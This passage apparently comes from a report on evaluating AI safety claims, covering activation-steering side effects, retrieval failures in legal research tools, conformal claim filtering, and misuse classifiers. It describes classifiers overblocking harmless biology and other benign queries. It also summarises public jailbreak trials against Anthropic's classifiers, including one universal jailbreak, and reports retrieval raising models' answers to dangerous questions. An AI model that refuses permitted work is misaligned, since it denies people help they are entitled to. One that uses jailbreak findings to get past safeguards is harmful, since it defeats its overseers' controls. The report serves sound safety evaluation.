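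One of the five methods used the difference of means, and three learned a vector by training. The fifth, partial orthogonalization, reduces a direction's overlap with the behaviour to be protected, then removes that direction from the activations. All five included explicit protection for answering from memory. The vector methods provided it by adding training examples in which the model correctly answered a question that came without a passage.

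The table gives the share of correct answers before and after steering with the difference of means.

| Model | Passage contradicts the model | No passage | Irrelevant passage |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama, 8 billion | 35% → 52% | 49% → 48% | 46% → 25% |
| Qwen, 7 billion | 55% → 80% | 42% → 40% | 25% → 4% |
| Llama, 3 billion | 52% → 62% | 32% → 27% | 22% → 4% |
| Gemma, 2 billion | 55% → 69% | 18% → 20% | 14% → 1% |

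The other methods had similar effects. Across all 20 combinations of method and model, accuracy rose by 8 to 27 points when the passage contradicted the model and fell by 10 to 25 points when the passage was irrelevant. The loss was larger than the gain in 13 of the 20. Without a passage, accuracy never changed by more than 7 points. Unrelated abilities mostly held up too, although one of the trained vectors cut the larger Llama's score on MMLU, a broad exam, from 55% to 28%.

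A developer who ran only the first two tests would therefore have approved most of these vectors. Whether they help in use depends on how many of the passages are irrelevant. If every question came with either a contradicting passage or an irrelevant one, steering with the difference of means would lower the larger Llama's overall accuracy once more than about 45% of the passages were irrelevant, and Qwen's once more than about 54% were. In the hospital's WardAssist, an irrelevant passage might be the handbook page for a drug with a similar name, and whether steering was worth using would depend on how often the search returned such pages.

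The explicit protection probably failed because its examples contained no irrelevant passages. It kept the model's behaviour stable when there was no text to rely on, whereas the vector made the model rely more on any text it was given. Developers could add irrelevant passages to the examples, but Goyal and Daumé warn, about refusals, that tuning on known failures may not carry over to new ones. Refusals showed the same pattern as hallucination. Steering models to refuse fewer harmless requests left their ordinary refusals largely intact but made those refusals easier to bypass.

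The drop in accuracy shows how many right answers the models lost, but it may overstate how often they were misled. Goyal and Daumé counted an answer as correct only if it matched the original one, so "Kentucky" and "the passage does not say" would both be wrong, although a pharmacist could tolerate the second kind of answer.

### A large gain on planted evidence, a small one on search results

In *Which Knowledge Should LLMs Trust?*, Lou, Hu and colleagues (2026) steered four models of 7 to 9 billion parameters along a similar direction, between the model's stored knowledge and the text in its prompt. On RGB, a test that supplies deliberately false evidence and rewards the model for following it, their method raised the score of an 8-billion-parameter Llama from 62% to 82%. On CRAG, where the passages are search results that may be long, out of date or only partly relevant, the four models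 gained between 1.1 and 2.5 points. That is much better than a collapse but far below the Llama model's 20-point gain on RGB, and CRAG is closer to what a deployed system would face.

They also measured how much steering reduces accuracy when no passage contradicts the model. On questions that the model had answered correctly, steering towards the text cut accuracy from 100% to between 85.5% and 91.7% on four datasets. Goyal and Daumé saw almost no loss in their version of this test. The two studies used different vectors and strengths, but the choice of questions may matter as much. Goyal and Daumé averaged over all questions, including the many that the model had got wrong, so newly correct answers could offset newly spoiled ones. An auditor should ask for both the average and the number of correct answers that steering spoiled.

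### How far the side effects spread

Testers can only find side effects in the behaviours they measure. In *Forecasting Side Effects of Activation Steering*, Ong, Sim and colleagues (2026) steered three models of 4 to 12 billion parameters towards one behaviour at a time and had a separate model score every answer from 1 to 4 on 67 behaviours. Between 33% and 50% of the pairs of steered and scored behaviours they tested showed a statistically significant side effect, or roughly 22 to 33 side effects for each steered behaviour. The typical significant effect was modest, at 0.20 to 0.25 points, but steering with random vectors moved the scores by only about 0.007 points.

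Much of this followed one broad pattern in which steering tended to make answers either more elaborate or more terse, and many other scores changed as a result. Some of the other effects would be hard to predict. For example, steering the 4-billion-parameter Gemma model towards thoroughness made it disclose more uncertainty, but steering it towards disclosing uncertainty made it less thorough.

Developers sometimes check a new vector by measuring its angle to the vector for a behaviour they want to protect, assuming that nearly perpendicular vectors won't interfere. The thoroughness example shows why this can't work in general, because the angle between two vectors is the same whichever one is applied, but the side effects were opposite. Across the whole set, the best similarity measure that Ong and colleagues tried explained at most 23% of the variation in side effects. A method that traces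 how a vector's effect travels through later layers did better, correctly predicting whether a major side effect would be an increase or a decrease in 68% to 78% of cases. Developers could use it to decide what to test first, but it is too inaccurate to replace the tests.

*SteeringSafety* (Siu, Crispino and colleagues, 2026) focused on safety-related behaviour, using 18 datasets that cover nine areas, including hallucination, bias, moral judgment and social behaviour such as flattery. It summarized side effects as the square root of the average squared change across all datasets outside the steered area. For instance, changes of +3, −4 and 0 points give √((9 + 16 + 0)/3), or about 2.9 points. Squaring stops gains and losses from cancelling out, but it also counts accidental improvements as side effects.

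Steering against hallucination worked unevenly. On the task of avoiding unsupported claims, two of the five methods improved accuracy by roughly half on an 8-billion-parameter Llama, but steering essentially failed on the 2-billion-parameter Gemma. In 4 of the 15 combinations of method and model, all on Gemma, steering increased hallucination on average.

Steering barely changed reasoning scores, whichever area it targeted, with an average side effect below 2%. Social behaviour was the most easily harmed, deteriorating by 76% in the worst case. Steering against hallucination also changed how often models agreed with left-leaning or right-leaning opinions. Depending on the model, the shift ranged from 28% to the left to 25% to the right. A hospital testing an assistant steered to hallucinate less would have little reason to check for changes in its political opinions.

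### Do constraints help?

The simplest constraint is to reject strong interventions. By default, Siu and colleagues discarded any setting that changed the model's predictions on ordinary instructions by more than a fixed amount. Without this filter, steering often had a larger effect on refusals and hallucination, but the side effects often more than doubled.

They also tried conditional steering, which adds the vector only if the prompt's activations resemble those of the prompts it is meant for, much like the gate that fixed context-aware decoding. It was typically the most effective setting against hallucination and increased side effects only slightly on average. But in at least one case the side effects were bad, as conditional steering against contradictions of the source text made the 8-billion-parameter Llama more biased, worse at moral judgments and more likely to answer harmful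 requests.

Other methods change the push itself. Many different activations lie equally far along a steering direction, and Nguyen, Nguyen and colleagues (2026), in *Minimizing Collateral Damage in Activation Steering*, choose the one that disturbs the rest of the model least. If h is the original activation and x the steered one, with both scaled to length 1, they minimize

(x − h)ᵀ Σ (x − h)

while holding x at a fixed angle to the steering direction. The matrix Σ comes from activations on reference text, and gives more weight to changes along directions that the model uses heavily. At equal steering success, this improved accuracy on unrelated tasks by up to 20% over plain vector addition, and it added 0.9% to 4% to the running cost. *Don't Lose Focus* (2026) addresses the same loss of general ability in a form of steering that acts on attention, where the push changes which earlier tokens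 the model attends to. Both methods target a loss that Goyal and Daumé found to be small in most cases. The damage from irrelevant passages is a different problem, since there the model's general abilities were intact.

In *STR*, Yu, Liu and colleagues (2026) directly protect a specified behaviour, in this case refusing harmful requests. They train a replacement for part of one layer, rewarding it for responding to steering while keeping the protected behaviour unchanged, and then apply an ordinary steering method to the new part. On datasets kept out of the training, this cut the failure rate of two steered Gemma models by nearly two thirds, compared with applying the same steering method to the original layer. The reduction held under distribution shift, but about one harmful request in eight still got through on the better model.

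The protection covers only what the developer thought to include. Only the vector is an inference-time patch, since the trained replacement is part of the weights.

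## How much does retrieval reduce false answers?

Steering can make a model follow the passages in its prompt more closely, but retrieval has to find the right passages first. Retrieval reduces false answers most when the model doesn't know the answer and a single up-to-date document contains it. It helps much less when the answer depends on which of several sources applies, or on reading a source carefully.

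Legal research provides the best field evidence, because vendors sold retrieval tools to lawyers as "hallucination-free" and outside researchers then tested them. In 2024 tests, three leading tools gave false or falsely sourced answers to 17–33% of questions.

### From question to cited answer

The technique's full name is retrieval-augmented generation, or RAG. Before anyone asks a question, the developer splits every document into short passages and runs each one through an embedding model, which turns text into a list of numbers. Texts on similar subjects get similar lists. The stored lists make up the index.

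The system turns each question into a list of numbers in the same way and ranks the passages by their similarity to it. A common method scales every list to length 1, multiplies the matching numbers and adds up the products. For example, with lists of only two numbers, if the question became (0.8, 0.6), a passage at (0.6, 0.8) would score 0.8 × 0.6 + 0.6 × 0.8 = 0.96, and a passage at (1, 0) would score 0.8. The system puts the top few passages into the prompt with the question, and the model writes an answer that links to its sources. A model asked for the year of an obscure court case can then take the year from a passage instead of guessing it.

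The similarity score does not measure whether a passage is true, still in force or relevant to the user's situation. Newer systems let the model judge the results and search again. *SoK* (Mishra, Niroula and colleagues, 2026), a survey of such systems, notes that the model can then recover from a poor first search, but an early error can also carry through the later steps.

### How each step can fail

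*Hallucination-Free?* (Magesh, Surani and colleagues, 2025) documented failures at almost every step in three commercial tools: Lexis+ AI, from LexisNexis, and Westlaw's AI-Assisted Research and Ask Practical Law AI, both from Thomson Reuters.

The search sometimes returned sources on the wrong subject. When Lexis+ AI was asked to define the "moral wrong doctrine", which concerns defendants who were mistaken about the facts, it relied on a source about moral turpitude, an unrelated term that sounds similar. In the two-number example, the moral turpitude passage would score 0.96 and the right passage 0.8.

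At other times there was nothing to retrieve. When Magesh and colleagues asked about notable opinions by Judge Luther A. Wilgarten, who is fictional, Lexis+ AI returned *Luther v. Locke*, a real case that another judge had decided.

Sources also go out of date and contradict one another. Lexis+ AI presented a California rule on searching cars as good law and cited the decision that had overturned it as support. On an employment law question, it reported that the standard was unsettled in one federal circuit, citing older lower court rulings alongside the appeals court decision that controlled the matter.

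A model can have the right source in its prompt and still misread it. Westlaw's tool reported that a court had recognized players' intellectual property in the online game Second Life, when the passage only described an announcement by the game's owner. It also cited a real Supreme Court decision, *Robers v. United States*, for the opposite of what the Court had held.

One safeguard may have made such errors harder to spot. Westlaw puts a red flag on cases that are no longer good law. In the graded sample, its AI tool never cited a flagged case, but it did repeat propositions from overruled cases without citing them. Magesh and colleagues suspect that the tool writes its statements first and adds citations afterwards, leaving out any flagged case. If so, the user gets the outdated law without the link that would have shown it was outdated.

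### 202 questions for three legal tools

Magesh and colleagues used 202 test questions, which they registered publicly in advance so that they could not choose questions based on the results. Of these, 80 were general research questions, 70 depended on a particular jurisdiction or a change in the law, 30 concerned simple facts about cases, and 22 contained a false premise. They ran the questions between March and May 2024 and graded every answer by hand.

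An answer counted as hallucinated if it contained a false statement or cited a source that did not support it. Refusals counted as incomplete, as did correct answers without citations. To test the grading, another person regraded 48 answers without seeing the original labels and agreed with 85.4% of those labels. Cohen's kappa, which corrects for agreement by chance and has a maximum of 1, was 0.77. The researchers later rechecked every answer labelled as hallucinated and got nearly identical results.

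| Tool | Accurate | Incomplete | Hallucinated | Average length in words |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Lexis+ AI | 65% | 18% | 17% | 219 |
| Westlaw AI-Assisted Research | 42% | 25% | 33% | 350 |
| Ask Practical Law AI | 20% | 62% | about 17% | 175 |

GPT-4, answering without any documents, hallucinated more often than all three legal tools, but part of the tools' advantage came from answering fewer questions. Excluding incomplete answers, about 21% of Lexis+ AI's answers were hallucinated, compared with 44% of Westlaw's and nearly half of Practical Law's. When Westlaw and Practical Law, both Thomson Reuters tools, did give an answer, it was not significantly more trustworthy than GPT-4's. This is more striking for Westlaw because its tool appears to run on GPT-4.

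The comparison may favour retrieval, since the researchers told GPT-4 in the prompt not to hedge "unless absolutely necessary". Running the same model with and without search would be a cleaner test.

Westlaw's answers were 1.6 times as long as those from Lexis+ AI, so each had more chances to contain a mistake. Westlaw's hallucination rate was about twice as high, so length could account for much of the gap but probably not all of it.

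The causes of error also differed. Poor retrieval contributed to 47% of Lexis+ AI's hallucinations and 20% of Westlaw's, while reasoning errors contributed to 28% of Lexis+ AI's and 61% of Westlaw's. (A hallucination could have several causes.) Better search could therefore prevent many of Lexis+ AI's hallucinations but a smaller share of Westlaw's, because Westlaw's model often made reasoning errors even when it had relevant documents. Correcting those errors probably takes a better model or a training fix.

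Magesh and colleagues deliberately made the questions difficult and did not try to estimate the error rate in everyday use. Their results refute the claim that retrieval has eliminated hallucination, but a law firm can't use them to estimate how many of its own answers would be wrong.

### What "hallucination-free" covered

LexisNexis advertised "100% hallucination-free linked legal citations", and a Thomson Reuters executive said that retrieval cut hallucinations "to nearly zero". On a narrow reading, the LexisNexis claim means only that each link leads to a real document. Magesh and colleagues point out that a tool that answered every question with a link to *Brown v. Board of Education* would meet that standard. They also warn that overstated claims could expose vendors to lawsuits.

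After the study appeared, LexisNexis conceded in *Stanford Study Finds Lexis+ AI Provides Accurate Responses* that no generative AI tool is completely accurate, and it limited its promise to the linked citations. Mike Dahn, Westlaw's head of product management, proposed in *How Harmful Are Errors in AI Research Results?* (2024) saying "errors" instead of "hallucinations", because many people use "hallucination" only for fabrications. This distinction is sensible, but it also shows how a vendor could report almost no hallucinations for a tool that often misstates the law. More recently, Thomson Reuters claimed in *Beyond chatbots* only that its newer product, CoCounsel Legal, reduces the risk of hallucination.

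The vendors also objected to the study itself, whose first version covered Ask Practical Law AI but not the main Westlaw tool. In a statement carried by the news site infoDOCKET, Thomson Reuters said that Practical Law, a collection of guides and templates, was not meant for research into cases and statutes. LawNext's *Stanford Will Augment Its Study Finding That AI Legal Research Tools Hallucinate* (2024) added that the "nearly zero" remark was about the Westlaw tool. Both objections were fair, but Thomson Reuters had turned down three requests for access to that tool. After the first results came out, it granted access, and the Westlaw tool hallucinated about twice as often as Practical Law but also gave twice as many accurate answers.

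Thomson Reuters also reported about 90% accuracy, or roughly one wrong answer in ten, in internal tests based on how customers use the product, according to Artificial Lawyer's *Thomson Reuters Contradicts Stanford GenAI Study* (2024). LexisNexis told Law360 Pulse that its own research showed a lower hallucination rate. Both companies may be right, since customers probably ask easier questions than researchers do, but neither backed its figure with a published benchmark.

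The 2024 rates come from older products and may not apply to their replacements. LexisNexis released its Protégé assistant in January 2025, and Thomson Reuters released CoCounsel Legal that August, according to LLRX's *"Hallucinations" by West & Lexis AI?* (2026).

### Newer tools

In July 2025, the evaluation company Vals AI tested three smaller legal products and ChatGPT with web search on 200 questions from law firms. Its report, *VLAIR* (2025), gives accuracy scores of 78% to 81% for the legal products and 80% for ChatGPT. The legal products scored 6 points higher for the quality of their sources. Because ChatGPT also searched for documents, the test compared specialist databases with the open web and did not measure what retrieval adds. The scores also do not show progress since 2024, because the questions and grading were different and each question came with a hint about which jurisdiction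 to search.

LexisNexis and Thomson Reuters are missing from the results. Vals AI let companies withdraw before publication, and Artificial Lawyer's *Vals Legal AI Research Eval* (2025) reported that at least one major vendor took part and then kept its scores private. The published figures may therefore overstate how well the market as a whole performs.

In *Benchmarking Legal RAG*, Afane, Hariri and colleagues (2026) tested Westlaw AI and Lexis+ AI on the narrow task of comparing laws across the 50 states. They asked 1,647 yes/no questions about unemployment insurance and took the answer key from a survey by attorneys at the US Department of Labor. Answering "yes" every time would have scored 50%. Westlaw AI scored 58% and Lexis+ AI 64%, while STARA, a research tool that some of the authors helped build, scored 83%.

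Of the two commercial tools, Westlaw found 91% of the provisions in the key, but half of its "yes" answers were wrong. Lexis found only 29%, and it changed its answer to 12 of 24 questions when asked about three states at a time instead of all of them. STARA also made mistakes, such as giving Michigan's benefit formula for years before October 2000, which is still printed in the state code.

These scores need some caution, partly because Westlaw accepted only 300 characters per query, so the researchers had to shorten the background to each question. The answer key also had gaps. When the researchers checked 181 "yes" answers from STARA that the key marked as wrong, they found that 135 were right, which raised STARA's accuracy to 92%. They did not correct the commercial scores in the same way. A corrected key would probably help Westlaw, which usually answered "yes", and could hurt Lexis,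 which usually answered "no".

The task is also unusually hard for retrieval, because to answer "no", a system has to establish that a state has no such law, and it will rarely find a passage that confirms this.

### Real cases, false quotations

In April 2026, the US Court of Appeals for the Sixth Circuit ruled on a defence lawyer's use of Thomson Reuters's newer CoCounsel product in *United States v. Farris*, without deciding the appeal itself. The judges became suspicious when the lawyer filed a brief under the file name "CoCounsel Skill Results". The brief attributed three quotations to real legal authorities, but none of the quoted sentences appeared in them, and the judges could not find similar wording anywhere else.

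The brief also misrepresented two earlier decisions. It said the court had reversed a sentence increase in *United States v. Washington*, when the court had upheld it. It cited *United States v. Anthony* as a case with no evidence that the defendant had supervised anyone, although the defendant had conceded being a supervisor.

The lawyer admitted that AI had produced the false quotations and that he had not checked the draft properly. The court denied him payment for the appeal, removed him from the case and referred him for possible discipline. It held that citing real authorities did not excuse him.

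One example isn't enough to estimate an error rate, and the lawyer had spent six hours adding to the draft himself. But it does show that a promise that cited cases exist is limited, because all three false quotations would have passed that test. An automatic comparison of each quotation with its source would have caught them.

### More passages, worse answers

If a search misses the right document, an obvious remedy is to retrieve more passages. *A Systems-Level Analysis of Sensitivity, Robustness, and Stability in Retrieval-Augmented Generation* (Muthyam, 2026) tests this with 500 questions, a collection of 20,958 paragraphs and a small language model, Flan-T5-base. The table gives averages over several passage lengths. F1 measures how much the words of an answer overlap with those of the correct one, from 0 (no overlap) to 1 (a perfect match).

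| Passages retrieved | Right paragraph found | Correct answer present in prompt | F1 of the model's answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 72.6% | 69.9% | 0.510 |
| 3 | 77.8% | 74.9% | 0.540 |
| 4 | 80.7% | 77.8% | 0.474 |
| 5 | 83.4% | 79.6% | 0.426 |

Retrieving five passages instead of three improved the search but made the model's answers worse. In the most extreme setting, the prompt contained the correct answer for 81.8% of the questions, but the model gave exactly that answer for only 19.6%. A developer who reported only the search success rate would have reported an improvement.

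Extra passages can distract a model, but this experiment may exaggerate the effect. The model could read only 512 tokens, and the average input with five passages was 470. Muthyam mentions truncation as a possible cause of the worst results. The prompt put the question after the passages, so cutting off the end would have removed the question. Current models can read far longer prompts, so the fall beyond three passages may not apply to them.

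Two other results don't depend on long prompts. Splitting the documents into 80-token passages made 23 of the 500 questions unanswerable before any search, because the splitting discarded or broke up the text containing the answer. Splitting them into 140-token passages made only 3 unanswerable. Muthyam also replaced some retrieved passages with random ones to roughly imitate a poor search. Raising the share replaced from 10% to 30% steadily lowered F1 from 0.548 to 0.442.

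### When the answer is in the documents

Newer models also do much worse when other text surrounds the answer. Indira Saravanan and Fraser (2026) gave 1,000 ordinary factual questions to five open models of 7 to 14 billion parameters in *RAG-Safety-Bench*. The models answered 4% to 10% correctly without documents and 82% to 92% with documents that contained the answer, which is the clearest evidence of how much retrieval can achieve. When the researchers mixed in distracting documents, accuracy fell to between 20% and 33%. They also limited how much text contained the answer in that setting, so distraction may not explain the whole drop. Every model still answered at least three times as many questions correctly as it had without documents.

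The legal results fit this pattern. In the Vals AI test, answers to questions involving more than one jurisdiction scored 14 points lower on average than answers to the rest. How current the collection is also matters. ChatGPT, searching the open web, beat the legal products on sources only in the category of questions that needed the latest information.

Retrieval should help the hospital's WardAssist most with questions such as the maximum daily dose of a new drug, if the current handbook lists it. It would help less if a pharmacist had to combine three entries to find a safe dose for a patient with kidney disease.

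A model that can use documents well can also use them to answer harmful questions. Indira Saravanan and Fraser asked the same five models for dangerous information, such as how to build a bomb, and supplied Wikipedia articles that contained the answer. The share of correct answers rose from 16% to 83% for Qwen, and from 10% to 41% for Phi, one of the two most resistant models. Irrelevant articles lowered the share to about 3% or less for every model. Retrieval that supports a safety claim about false answers can therefore undermine one about harmful answers.

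## Can a separate checker certify what a model says?

Retrieval gives a model better evidence, but the model can still misread it, so many systems add a checker. A checker for false statements can come with a mathematical guarantee, for instance that at least 90% of filtered answers will contain no false claim. That figure is an average in which blank answers count as successes, and it holds only while the cases in use resemble the labelled examples used to set the threshold. Checkers that block dangerous requests have no such guarantee, though some have withstood thousands of hours of attempts to defeat them.

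### One claim at a time

A long answer is often only partly right, so checkers for false claims usually assess each claim separately. A language model first splits the answer into short claims that each make sense alone. A scorer then gives each claim a number, which should be higher the more likely the claim is to be true. The checker drops every claim that scores at or below a threshold, and a language model merges the rest back into prose.

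*Language Models with Conformal Factuality Guarantees* (Mohri and Hashimoto, 2024) applied this procedure to short biographies written by GPT-4. In the biography of the Canadian journalist Michael Valpy, the procedure removed his date and place of birth and a line about award nominations, but kept his work for The Globe and Mail, his books and his teaching.

The scorer can be an entailment model, a small classifier trained to judge whether one text supports another. It compares each claim with a source document. A language model can instead rate the claim, with or without the document. Mohri and Hashimoto got good results without documents by sampling five more answers to the same question and counting how many repeated the claim.

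### Setting the threshold from labelled examples

Conformal filtering, which Mohri and Hashimoto introduced, sets the threshold so that all the claims left in an answer are true with probability at least 1 − α, where the developer picks the error rate α. A developer who chose the threshold by trial and error wouldn't know how often false claims get through.

The developer first collects calibration cases, which are answers whose claims someone has labelled true or false. For each answer, the developer finds the lowest threshold that removes every false claim. Suppose an answer has four claims, with scores of 0.9 (true), 0.7 (false), 0.5 (true) and 0.3 (false). The threshold for that answer is 0.7, the score of its highest-scoring false claim.

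With *n* calibration cases, the developer sorts these thresholds from smallest to largest and takes the one at position (*n* + 1)(1 − α), rounded up. For 19 cases and α = 0.1, that is 20 × 0.9 = 18, so the filter uses the 18th smallest. If that threshold is 0.82, the filter keeps only claims that score above it. In the example answer, it would keep only the first claim and remove the true claim at 0.5 along with the two false ones.

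This works because, if nothing sets the next live answer apart from the 19 calibration cases, the threshold it needs is equally likely to have any rank from 1st to 20th among all 20. The filter lets a false claim through only if the live answer needs a stricter threshold than the 18th smallest in the calibration set, which would rank it 19th or 20th. The chance of that is 2 in 20, or 10%.

The proof does not depend on how the model works or how good the scorer is. A hospital that rents its model could therefore use the method. A bad scorer would cause the method to remove true claims, but the guarantee would still hold.

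Strict targets need many labelled examples, however, because α can't be smaller than 1/(*n* + 1). To promise at most 1 bad answer in 2,000, the rate in the WardAssist claim, the hospital would need at least 1,999 labelled answers. With exactly that many, it would have to use the strictest threshold that any of them needed.

### What the 90% covers

Exchangeability is the statistical assumption that nothing sets the live case apart from the calibration cases. If someone shuffled them all together, their order would give no clue to which one was live. In practice, the live questions must come from the same mix as the labelled ones, and the same model, splitter and scorer must handle both. Distribution shift or an unannounced model update can break the assumption.

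Even when the assumption holds, the 90% is an average over all questions, as Mohri and Hashimoto acknowledge. Suppose nine in ten of the hospital's questions are about adults and the rest are about children. If 95% of the filtered answers about adults are free of false claims but only 45% of those about children are, the overall rate is 0.9 × 95% + 0.1 × 45% = 90%. The guarantee holds even though 55% of the filtered answers about children contain a false claim.

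Later methods address this limitation. According to *Conformal Policy Control* (2026), *Large language model validity via enhanced conformal prediction methods* (Cherian, Gibbs and Candès, 2024) extends the guarantee to subgroups of questions. *Multi-LLM Adaptive Conformal Inference for Reliable LLM Responses* (2026) combines the scores of several models, and reports that its method provides group-level guarantees while keeping substantially more of the true claims. The developer still has to name the groups in advance.

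The 90% is also an average over all the calibration sets the developer might have drawn, whereas a real product usually has one set and one threshold. With 19 calibration cases, there is about an 8% chance that the threshold will leave fewer than 80% of later answers free of false claims. Mohri and Hashimoto saw this effect when they split 50 questions in half 1,000 times, each time setting the threshold on one half and testing it on the other. The average closely matched the target, but single results typically differed from it by about 9 percentage points, partly because each test used only 25 answers. With 1,000 calibration cases, the variation due to the choice of set falls to about 1 percentage point.

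Their filter raised the share of GPT-4's biographies with no false claims from under a third to about 80% by removing about half of the claims. For answers to questions that people had typed into Google, it raised that share from 78% to 93% by removing about a quarter of the claims. These figures come from 50 questions per dataset, which the researchers labelled by hand because they had found many errors in earlier crowdsourced labels.

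Filtering suits a list of facts better than a chain of reasoning. In one maths problem, GPT-4 had to add three powers of the imaginary number *i* and got one wrong. The filter removed the faulty step and the wrong total, leaving the user a correct but unfinished sum. In other cases, it could remove a step and keep a later one that depends on it. *Conformal Language Model Reasoning with Coherent Factuality* (2025) therefore uses a map of which claims depend on which to keep only claims that are true and consistent with one another. *Though Language Models Err While They Strive* (2026) objects that the true dependencies may not be available in practice.

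The guarantee also does not cover omissions. If the filter keeps "the usual dose is 1 g" and drops "halve it in liver disease", every remaining claim is true, but the answer has become more dangerous for patients with liver disease.

### Counting the blank answers

An answer with no claims contains no false ones, so a filter could meet any target by deleting everything. Chen, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Is Conformal Factuality for RAG-Based LLMs Robust?*, set out to measure how much of the method's apparent success comes from this. (They are a different group from the one behind the CONCOR benchmark.)

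They used three datasets:

- FActScore, which asks for short biographies of 601 people and pairs each with a Wikipedia page
- MATH, a collection of 12,446 competition problems, for which a language model wrote background notes
- Natural Questions, about 10,000 real search queries with passages that answer them

For the last two, most experiments used about 1,000 sampled questions. The open models came from four families (Qwen3, Llama 3, SmolLM2 and gpt-oss) and ranged from 135 million to 117 billion parameters. The answering model always received a reference text with enough information to answer the question, so the results don't cover retrieval failures.

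The usual measure, empirical factuality, is the share of answers with no false claim, so a blank answer counts as a success. Chen and colleagues added four other measures. The table applies all five to an invented batch of 100 filtered answers, of which 60 are blank, 35 contain only true claims and 5 contain a false one. Before filtering, 80 of the answers had enough correct information to answer the question, and 30 still do.

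| Measure | What it counts | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Empirical factuality | Answers with no false claim, including blanks | 95% |
| Non-empty rate | Answers with at least one claim left | 40% |
| Non-vacuous empirical factuality | Answers with no false claim, among those that are not blank | 35 of 40, or 87.5% |
| Sufficient correctness | Answers with enough correct information to answer the question | 30% |
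| Conditional sufficient correctness | The same, among answers that had enough before filtering | 30 of 80, or 37.5% |

A vendor could truthfully advertise the 95% figure even though one in eight non-blank answers contains a false claim. In the real experiments, filters with strict targets kept few true claims, whichever scorer they used, and were less useful because they left many answers blank. An auditor who is given such a guarantee should also ask what share of answers are not blank.

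There is also some doubt about which claims are true, because Chen and colleagues used a small commercial model, gpt-5-nano, to label most of them. As a check, two graduate students independently labelled 200 claims from the biographies. The model's labels matched one student's on 76.5% of the claims and the other's on 77%, while the two students' labels matched on only 73%. The model is therefore about as reliable as one student, but a 95% guarantee based on such labels means only that gpt-5-nano would label no claim false in 95% of answers.

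### When live cases stop matching

Chen and colleagues then deliberately broke the exchangeability assumption. They set the threshold once with 50 examples from the model under test, and once with Mohri and Hashimoto's 50 hand-labelled examples from GPT-4. With the GPT-4 examples, factuality could fall below the target, especially when the target was high, and the drop was large on MATH. Some entailment scorers seemed robust to the change when Qwen3-4B wrote the answers, but they kept far fewer true claims, and their robustness did not carry over reliably to Llama or SmolLM2.

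People labelled the GPT-4 examples and gpt-5-nano labelled the others, so some of the shortfall may come from the labelling. Even so, if the vendor replaces model M, the hospital has to label a new set of answers before it can make the same promise again.

In a second test, the researchers replaced 10%, 25% or 50% of the true claims in the answers with plausible false ones written by a language model. Factuality fell sharply on all three datasets, even at 10% on MATH. The test is harsh because they kept only falsehoods that a model rated as ones it might have produced itself. The result doesn't contradict the theorem, which doesn't cover such cases, but a deployed system may well encounter convincing errors that were missing from its calibration set.

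One remedy is to add similar false claims to the calibration set. In a test where 25% of the claims were planted falsehoods, calibrating with 10% falsehoods left factuality well below the target, while calibrating with 25% restored it. But the higher share made the threshold stricter, which removed many correct claims and left far more answers blank. The developer would also have to know in advance how common the falsehoods will be.

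### Small scorers do as well as large ones

Chen and colleagues found that checking every claim in an answer need not take more computation than generating the answer. On the biographies, an entailment model with 184 million parameters scored claims as well as or better than language models many times its size, with what they put at less than a hundredth of the computation. However, their own estimates give a ratio of about 1 to 29 for a single pass of gpt-oss-20b, a mid-sized open model. The larger saving would fit their usual practice of having the language model score each claim five times and averaging the results.

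On MATH, the language models kept more true claims than the small scorer, so its advantage does not extend to every task. Larger language models were not reliably better scorers. The smallest Qwen3 model, with 0.6 billion parameters, did as well as the 32-billion-parameter one on all three datasets. Giving the scorer the reference text helped, as did asking for a number instead of a yes or no.

### Classifiers that block misuse

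Developers of the most capable models also use checkers to stop people from getting help with weapons or cyberattacks. Conformal filtering can't give a guarantee here, because attackers choose inputs to defeat the safeguard, and those inputs differ from the calibration cases. The evidence comes instead from paying skilled people to try to get past the checkers and recording what they find.

Anthropic's *Constitutional Classifiers* (2025) describes an early design in which one classifier read the user's input and another read the model's output. Anthropic wrote a list of rules about allowed and forbidden content, used its model Claude to generate examples of both, and trained the classifiers on them. The classifiers cut the success rate of 10,000 machine-written jailbreak prompts from 86% to 4.4%. The prompts included many of the most effective known jailbreaks, so the 86% probably overstates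 how often Claude's training alone would fail against ordinary misuse.

Anthropic then invited the public to spend a week trying to break the system. The 339 participants who got past at least one of the eight test questions together spent about 3,700 hours on it. Nobody passed all eight in the first five days, but four people had by the end. One of them used a universal jailbreak, a single method that works across many different requests. The trial was easier than a real attack would be, because an automatic grader told participants at once whether they had succeeded and Anthropic did not update the classifiers during the week.

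The 2025 version also increased the compute needed to run the model by 23.7%. Anthropic's *Next-generation Constitutional Classifiers* describes a successor that adds about 1%. A linear probe, which reuses activations the model has already computed, screens every conversation and passes suspicious exchanges to a larger classifier. That classifier reads the question and answer together, because an answer can look harmless on its own. The probe and the classifier then decide jointly whether to block the exchange. *Constitutional Classifiers++* (2026), the paper on this work, reports that the new system was the most robust of four designs.

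In more than 1,700 hours and 198,000 attempts, testers found one serious weakness in the new classifiers and no universal jailbreak. This doesn't mean the failure rate is 1 in 198,000, because the attempts weren't a random sample of ordinary use, as the hospital's 6,000 reviewed answers were, and an attacker who finds a weakness can use it repeatedly.

OpenAI's *GPT-5.6 System Card* (2026) describes a similar arrangement. A fast classifier flags conversations about biology, chemistry or cybersecurity and sends them to a slower model, which reasons about the content and blocks high-risk answers. In the two larger GPT-5.6 models, further classifiers monitor the activations and can pause an answer partway through while another check determines whether it is harmful. On a deliberately difficult test set, the full system caught 94.8% of high-risk biology cases and 80.6% of high-risk cybersecurity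 cases. The set included many borderline cases, so the rates in use may be quite different.

### False alarms

Blocking more harmful requests usually means blocking more harmless ones too. Anthropic's newer classifiers refused 0.05% of harmless queries during a month of real traffic on one of its models. That rate is low, but safeguards on more capable models have been much stricter.

For example, when a classifier flags a request to Claude Fable 5, which Anthropic released in June 2026, the system sends the request to a less capable model. Anthropic's *Improving Fable 5's biology safeguards* (2026) reports that the company blocked almost all biology questions at launch, including many about symptoms and lab results. In August, it rewrote the rules with advice from experts and retrained the classifier, which cut these fallbacks by about 85%. Requests that could serve either medicine or weapons,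 including some in toxicology, still go to the weaker model.

For cybersecurity, Anthropic sorts requests into four categories, from prohibited to benign, and adds a safety margin. Requests inside the margin are probably harmless, but the classifier blocks many of them in case it has misjudged them. Anthropic made the margin wider for Fable 5 than for earlier models. Claim filtering involves the same trade-off, because a stricter threshold also removes true claims.

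Users may not be able to see what caused a false alarm. According to Anthropic's *Why Claude switched models in your conversation with Opus 5*, the classifiers on Opus 5 check everything the model reads, including files, search results and stored memory. A document the user has never opened can therefore trigger a false alarm.

### Do the safeguards hold?

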